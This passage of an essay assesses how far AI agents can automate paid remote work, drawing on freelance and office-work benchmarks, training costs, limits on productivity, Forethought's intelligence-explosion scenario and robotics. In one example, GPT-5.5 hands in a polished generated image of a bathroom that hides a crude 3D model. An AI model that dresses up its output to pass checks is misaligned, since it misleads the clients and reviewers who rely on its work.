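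Human judges compare the agent's work with the freelancer's. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work to be at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1%. Scale Labs, which developed the test with the Center, now ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first with 21.25%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 20.83% and Claude Fable 5.1 with 17.92%.

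The top two scored 51 and 50 out of 240 projects. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from about 17% to 27%. Newer models may do better. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record in November on Epoch AI's index of general capability.

Part of the rise since 2025 comes from better scaffolds. The first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By July, agents had up to 24 hours and a computer with more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent criticised their work until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The models also improved, since Fable 5 scored almost twice as high as Opus 4.8 in the same round of tests. However, Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project instead of $50, because it costs more per token.

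If Fable 5 had used its full budget on every project, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, compared with the average of about $600 per project that the original clients paid. It used less than the full budget on most projects, so the actual cost per acceptable result was lower, but a client would also have to pay someone to find the 38 acceptable results among the 240.

The Center tried to have a model do that checking. It tuned an automated judge on earlier agents and applied it to two newer ones. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas people accepted 6.3%, and it accepted 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, whereas people accepted 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that it had made with an image generator, but the actual 3D model was crude. A judge would have to open the 3D model in the right program to notice this, and current agents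 are weak at operating such programs.

OpenAI's GDPval tests office work across a much wider range of occupations. According to *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), OpenAI picked 44 occupations in which people do much of their work digitally, from the nine industries that contribute most to US output. Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, such as preparing a quote for medical equipment or a report on an insurance claim. Other experts then compared the model's work with a professional's and chose the one they preferred or declared a tie.

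GPT-5.2 Pro had the top score in February 2026. Its work won 60% of the comparisons and tied 14%, for a score of 74%. Brand and Burnham thought Claude Opus 4.6 might score higher in an official test. Both models are now several generations old.

### How one model can score 71% and 2.5%

GPT-5.2 scored about 71% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. A reader might conclude from the first result alone that the model could already do most office work, or from the second alone that it could do almost no paid work.

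The gap probably exists mainly because the two tests cover different kinds of work. GDPval tasks are mostly research and writing, delivered as text or office files. The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index mostly require visual or audio work, which models have been much worse at producing. A new model that writes better reports could therefore score higher on GDPval but not on the Remote Labor Index, while one that learns to operate 3D software could do the opposite.

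The length of the work is a less convincing explanation. The freelance projects took people an average of 29 hours, compared with 7 for the GDPval tasks, but agents did no worse on the freelance projects that took people longer. Current agents can't transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled person can do quickly, yet they can make some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. The Center for AI Safety concludes that METR's time horizons don't suit this mixture of work. The uneven results also weaken Zvi's argument about correlated abilities, though less than it might seem, because the parts of one job probably have more in common than music and 3D design do.

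Mercor's APEX-Agents tests work that is closer to GDPval's, but models score much lower on it. Its tasks come from banking, consulting and corporate law and take experts about two hours. Opus 4.6 led with 30% in February. The agent has to find the relevant documents among many irrelevant files, whereas GDPval and the Remote Labor Index supply only the files it needs. The developers also revised the APEX-Agents tasks to make them harder for models.

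Neither 74% nor 21% measures how much of the economy AI can automate, because experts invented the GDPval tasks and the freelance projects come from one part of one market. The human level is also well below 100%. If two equally skilled freelancers did the same projects, judges would sometimes prefer the first one's work, which would lower the second one's score.

In both tests, the agent receives one set of instructions and can't ask questions. Brand and Burnham expect that high scores would shift people towards delegating and checking work, without automating whole jobs. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a small test that was closer to a real workplace. Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short articles, and concluded that the models could "not yet" automate the organisation.

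Language models have also improved substantially on longer professional tasks with checkable results. On Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which has 122 public tasks from 55 sub-industries, Gemini 4 Carbon fully passed 45.9% of the tasks and earned 77.4% of the available marks.

Like the APEX-Accounting score, these scores don't refute Douglas's claim, because they measure how much models still have to be taught, not whether teaching them would work. A better test would be to pick 50 of the failed freelance projects, train a model on many similar projects, and count how many of the 50 it could then complete.

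### Getting the data out of firms

To teach models a firm's tasks, developers need to know how people do them. Douglas thought that recordings of people's screens would help a lot, but most of those screens belong to firms that have reasons not to share the recordings. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) observes that companies selling AI to businesses now promise never to train on their customers' data. A firm's advantage may come from its data, and its competitors could end up using a model trained on that data.

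Forethought, a research organisation, suggests that an AI company could buy a firm's data for more than the firm expects to earn from it, because the data is worth more across the whole economy than to one firm. Alternatively, the AI company could train a model that only that firm may use. Forethought finds the second option more convincing, but grants that firms might distrust the AI company, employees might resist, and laws might delay the use of customers' data.

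An exclusive deal has another drawback with today's algorithms, which need a lot of data. If 5,000 accounting clients each insist on a private model, no model can learn from more than one client's records. The small firm's 300 bills a month may be far too few to teach a model about unusual transactions, while the 1.5 million from all the clients might be enough. Forethought can accept this drawback more easily than Douglas can, because Forethought expects a future algorithm that needs much less data.

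AI companies can also hire firms' former employees to teach models their work without the firms' permission. OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations, in an effort called Project Mercury. Such demonstrations can teach a model how bankers generally work, but not how one particular bank works or facts specific to one business, such as that half of its van lease is for private use.

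Recordings of normal work may also leave out unusual cases. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist, disagree about how much this will slow AI down. Narayanan thinks models will often have to learn such cases inside real organisations, where mistakes can have serious consequences and few people want to be the first to try an unfinished system. Cotra replied that a model trained on games, code and simulations might learn how to learn, and so need little practice on the real task. Narayanan agreed that strong transfer of this kind would count against his view.

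### A price for every task on the list

The cost argument is the easiest part of the claim to check roughly. O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, contains about 19,000 task descriptions. If teaching a model each task cost $1 million, enough for 50 website replicas or for fewer replicas and a lot of experts' time, the total would be about $19 billion. Mechanize's launch announcement, which Zvi quotes, puts US wages at about $18 trillion a year, so the training would cost about 0.1% of one year's wages.

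That result depends heavily on the assumptions. An O*NET description can be very broad. One entry for bookkeeping clerks covers reconciling records or reporting discrepancies in them, which for the small firm would include the bank statement, the supplier that sends every invoice twice and the late card statement in August. If each description stands for 100 tasks that need separate training, the total is 100 times as high:

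| Separate tasks | Cost per task | Total | Share of a year's US wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19,000 | $1 million | $19 billion | 0.1% |
| 19,000 | $10 million | $190 billion | 1% |
| 1.9 million | $1 million | $1.9 trillion | 11% |
| 1.9 million | $10 million | $19 trillion | 106% |

The wage figure includes physical work. If only half of all wages pay for work at a computer, every percentage doubles. Even then, the investment in the third row could pay for itself within a year or two if the training worked and the models were cheap to run. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology.

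Some tasks aren't worth teaching to a model, even if the average task is. Dividing $18 trillion in yearly wages by 19,000 tasks gives about $950 million per task, so saving just over 0.1% of that would repay $1 million in training within a year. But in an occupation with 500 workers who each earn $80,000 and split their time equally among 20 tasks, each task accounts for only $2 million a year in wages. If training cost $10 million per task, it would take at least five years to pay for itself, even if it saved all of those wages.

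A training environment is much worse value for a task that exists in only one firm. Suppose an employee of the small firm spends two hours a week on a task that no other firm does in quite the same way. At $40 an hour, the task costs about $4,000 a year. A $20,000 environment would take five years to pay for itself, even if the model did the task perfectly and cost nothing to run. If the employee could teach the model by spending an hour on a written explanation, the firm would recover the cost of that hour within a week.

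The United States has roughly six million firms with employees. If each has 50 such tasks, building an environment for every one would cost $6 trillion, a third of a year's wages, to automate work worth $1.2 trillion a year. Douglas is probably right that the cost is trivial for common tasks, but it isn't trivial for the work that makes each firm different. A model would have to learn that work from a few notes, examples or corrections, as the bookkeeper does.

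### How much the remaining tasks limit the gain

Suppose a share s of the work needed to produce something becomes free and instant. If one unit used to take an hour of a person's time, it now takes 1 − s hours, so output per worker rises to at most

1 / (1 − s)

times its old level, as long as each unit still needs the remaining work. Automating half the work doubles output at most. Automating 90% raises it tenfold, and automating 99% raises it a hundredfold. Going from 90% to 99% therefore multiplies the limit by ten, as much as automating the first 90% did.

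Checking the model's work lowers the gain. Suppose an agency gives Opus 5.5 every freelance project, keeps the 21% that are good enough and has its staff redo the rest. If the successful projects are as long as the others, output per worker could rise by 27%. If checking each result takes a tenth as long as doing the project, the gain falls to 13%. The agency could do better by learning in advance which projects suit the model and sending it only those.

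Language models could still have drastic effects on employment despite these limits. Zvi objects that sceptics treat automating 90% of a job as if it hardly mattered. If ten people do the same job and a model takes over 90% of it, one person can do what is left, so the firm can either lay off the other nine or keep two people and double its output. Which happens depends on how much more customers want to buy at the lower price.

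The limit assumes that the mix of work stays the same. But a firm may switch to products that need less human work, and customers may accept an automated service that leaves something out. For example, many people would book a holiday through software without an agent's advice, so the time spent giving advice would no longer limit how many bookings one worker could handle.

### Work that changes while models learn it

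A model may learn every task on today's list and still fall behind as the work changes. Narayanan describes jobs as bundles of tasks, and expects jobs to shift towards whatever AI can't yet do. Cotra gives the example of measuring AI by the share of software problems it solves on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. As AI solves the easier problems, people are left with the ones it can't solve, so that share could stay flat while the models get much better.

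Freelance markets show some of this change. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, finds that clients are combining tasks in new ways and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more work. Some of the new work is repairing what AI produced. According to Search Engine Journal's *AI Slop Cleanup Job Listings Up 87%, Report Says*, Freelancer.com had 10,760 listings for such repairs between August 2025 and June 2026. One editor spent two to three hours fixing each card in a tarot deck of about 100 AI-generated images, whose figures had extra fingers and two left feet.

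Demand for some other work has fallen. The same article cites a study that found that posts for the writing and coding jobs most exposed to automation fell 21% relative to less exposed ones within eight months of ChatGPT's launch. The repair jobs may not last, because image generators may stop making errors such as extra fingers. Zvi expects that AI will eventually be able to take over new jobs as soon as they appear.

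Whether people stay ahead depends on how quickly work changes and how long models take to learn the new work. If a tenth of all work is new each year, and collecting data and training a model on it takes six months, about 5% of work is uncovered at any time. Output per worker could still rise up to twentyfold. If collecting data and training take two years, about 20% is uncovered and output per worker could rise at most fivefold. The rate of change and the training times are guesses, but they show why learning speed would matter even with unlimited money.

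### A faster learner from automated research

Forethought accepts much of this case against today's methods. It says that automating the whole economy with current algorithms would need a huge amount of data. But it answers the objection that developers would need millions of recorded examples of every job by arguing that they don't have to use current algorithms.

In Forethought's scenario, AI companies first automate their own research. They have an advantage there because they can see exactly where a model fails at their own work and design training to correct it. This starts with a model, or many copies of one, that can make about as much research progress without people as people can without AI. The models then improve AI software faster and faster inside data centres, which Forethought calls a software intelligence explosion. Better software achieves the same ability with less computing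 power and data, so the process doesn't depend on an ever-growing supply of data.

Forethought expects two problems with data to slow this down. First, the first AIs that do research will have learned today's methods from millions of human-written articles, tutorials and programs. No such material will exist for the methods they invent, so they may be worse at using them. Second, companies can now improve training data by paying experts, but once the models are better than the experts, the models will have to create better data themselves.

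The argument is that these problems slow every step by about the same proportion. Suppose three successive improvements would otherwise take 12, 6 and 3 months. If each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, so progress still accelerates. This works only if the proportion doesn't grow. If the steps took 1.5, 3 and 6 times as long as they otherwise would, each would take 18 months and progress would not accelerate.

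Forethought then expects AI researchers to find a learning algorithm that needs no more data than a person does. Human brains prove that such learning is possible. The researchers could improve training from scratch, develop better ways to learn from the context window, have models generate practice material from a small amount of real data, or look for an entirely new approach.

An algorithm developed on code and simulations might not work on ordinary jobs. Forethought answers that trained networks generalise badly but learning algorithms generalise well. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the algorithm behind Google DeepMind's AlphaZero can train networks to master either game. The transformer was designed for text but also works for images and sound. Companies could also test the new algorithm on unfamiliar digital tasks, such as using specialised accounting software, before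 relying on it elsewhere.

With such an algorithm, collecting the data could be quick. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore head cameras for four months, they would record over 300 years of experience per job. Covering 1,000 occupations would take a million people, and paying each of them $10,000 would cost $10 billion. The AI would learn skills specific to one role by following the person doing the job, as an apprentice does. Forethought guesses that AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of the end of the software explosion.

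Forethought concedes that automating the whole economy quickly would require an algorithmic advance. More data can't give a model the ability to learn from as little experience as a person has, because that ability consists of needing less data. Forethought therefore expects something like Douglas's outcome but rejects his claim that existing algorithms could reach it with a practical amount of data. It thinks the necessary advance may come quickly.

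The argument is probably weakest at the beginning. Forethought itself says that a lack of data could significantly delay automated AI research, because few records show how researchers decide what to try, and reinforcement learning still generalises poorly. It also says that a shortage of computing power could very plausibly prevent the explosion, if many improvements to algorithms only help in larger training runs.

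Four months of recording would also miss consequences that take longer to appear. With 1,000 bookkeepers, some would probably prepare annual accounts during the recording, so the AI would have examples of how people do them. But even with 300 years of experience in total, the recordings would cover at most four months after any decision, so they wouldn't show whether buying a second van in the first month turned out well a year later.

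### Erdil's longer timeline

In 2025, Erdil expected AI to be able to do all remote work around 2045. His co-founder, Tamay Besiroglu, expected this about five years sooner. Erdil thought AI still lacked several basic abilities. Besiroglu estimated that AI had gained one large new ability about every three years, each requiring roughly a thousandfold increase in computing power. He saw room for only another thousandfold or ten-thousandfold increase before AI absorbed a substantial share of world output. At the earlier rate, that would be enough for about one more such ability, but he listed several that might be missing, including long-term coherence, independent action and a full understanding of images and sound.

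Zvi objected that AI also improves through better algorithms and scaffolds, which may matter more as computing power becomes harder to add. The estimate also depends on what counts as one large ability, and a handful of past examples can give only a rough rate.

Erdil had a good answer to the kind of evidence Forethought takes from AlphaZero. Researchers impressed by how it learned board games from scratch tried the approach on mathematics and other fields, where he said it didn't work very well. AlphaZero's algorithm could move from chess to Go because both have fixed rules, a perfect simulator and a clear winner, all of which are missing from a firm's relations with its customers.

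Some later evidence weakens his case. Besiroglu said in the same interview that he would change his mind substantially if a model could finish an arbitrary video game it had never seen in training. According to Mantell and Stewart, the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of their runs at its basic difficulty within six months of 2026. That game has been popular for years, so models have probably read a lot about it. The ARC-AGI-3 games come closer to the novelty his test requires, but they are tiny. None of these games involves as much interaction with other people as most remote jobs do.

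### Work that needs hands

Douglas and Bricken never claimed that their argument covered physical work. Bricken said that even opening a door was still very hard for robot hands, and pointed to Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often find reasoning easier than movement. Erdil similarly said that he couldn't ask Claude to move a cup. Zvi answered that he had seen robots controlled by language models do that. Moving a cup in a demonstration is still far from doing it reliably in any kitchen.

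Douglas attributed the paradox mostly to a lack of data. Programmers have put enormous amounts of code online, but nobody has published an equivalent record of how people move. If a reasonable fraction of the population wore motion sensors all day, he said, robotics would progress as fast as software engineering. He expected physical work to lag behind office work by about a decade. He said this in 2025, and robots may have improved a good deal since.

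Driving is the best-developed example. Waymo's cars carry paying passengers without a driver, which shows that extensive training on a single physical task can work. But Waymo began as a Google project in 2009, and its system has driven more than 200 million miles on real roads. Few physical jobs are valuable enough to justify that much effort, and most require more varied movements than driving.

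Forethought's head cameras would supply some of the missing data, but a camera doesn't record how hard a worker grips a pipe or how a screw feels when it starts to slip. A robot would have to learn that from other sensors or by practising. Practice in the real world is slow and can break things, and a simulation helps only if it models friction, weight and wear accurately. A learning algorithm as efficient as a person's would reduce the practice needed, but someone would still have to build and maintain the robots.

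Software could change physical jobs before robots do. Bricken described a future he found disturbing, in which people wear earphones and glasses while an AI tells them what to pick up. The small firm might hire a less experienced worker who uses a model to identify which part to replace. But if 40% of the firm's work is physical and takes as long as before, output per worker could rise to at most 2.5 times its current level, even if a model did all the office work perfectly and for free.
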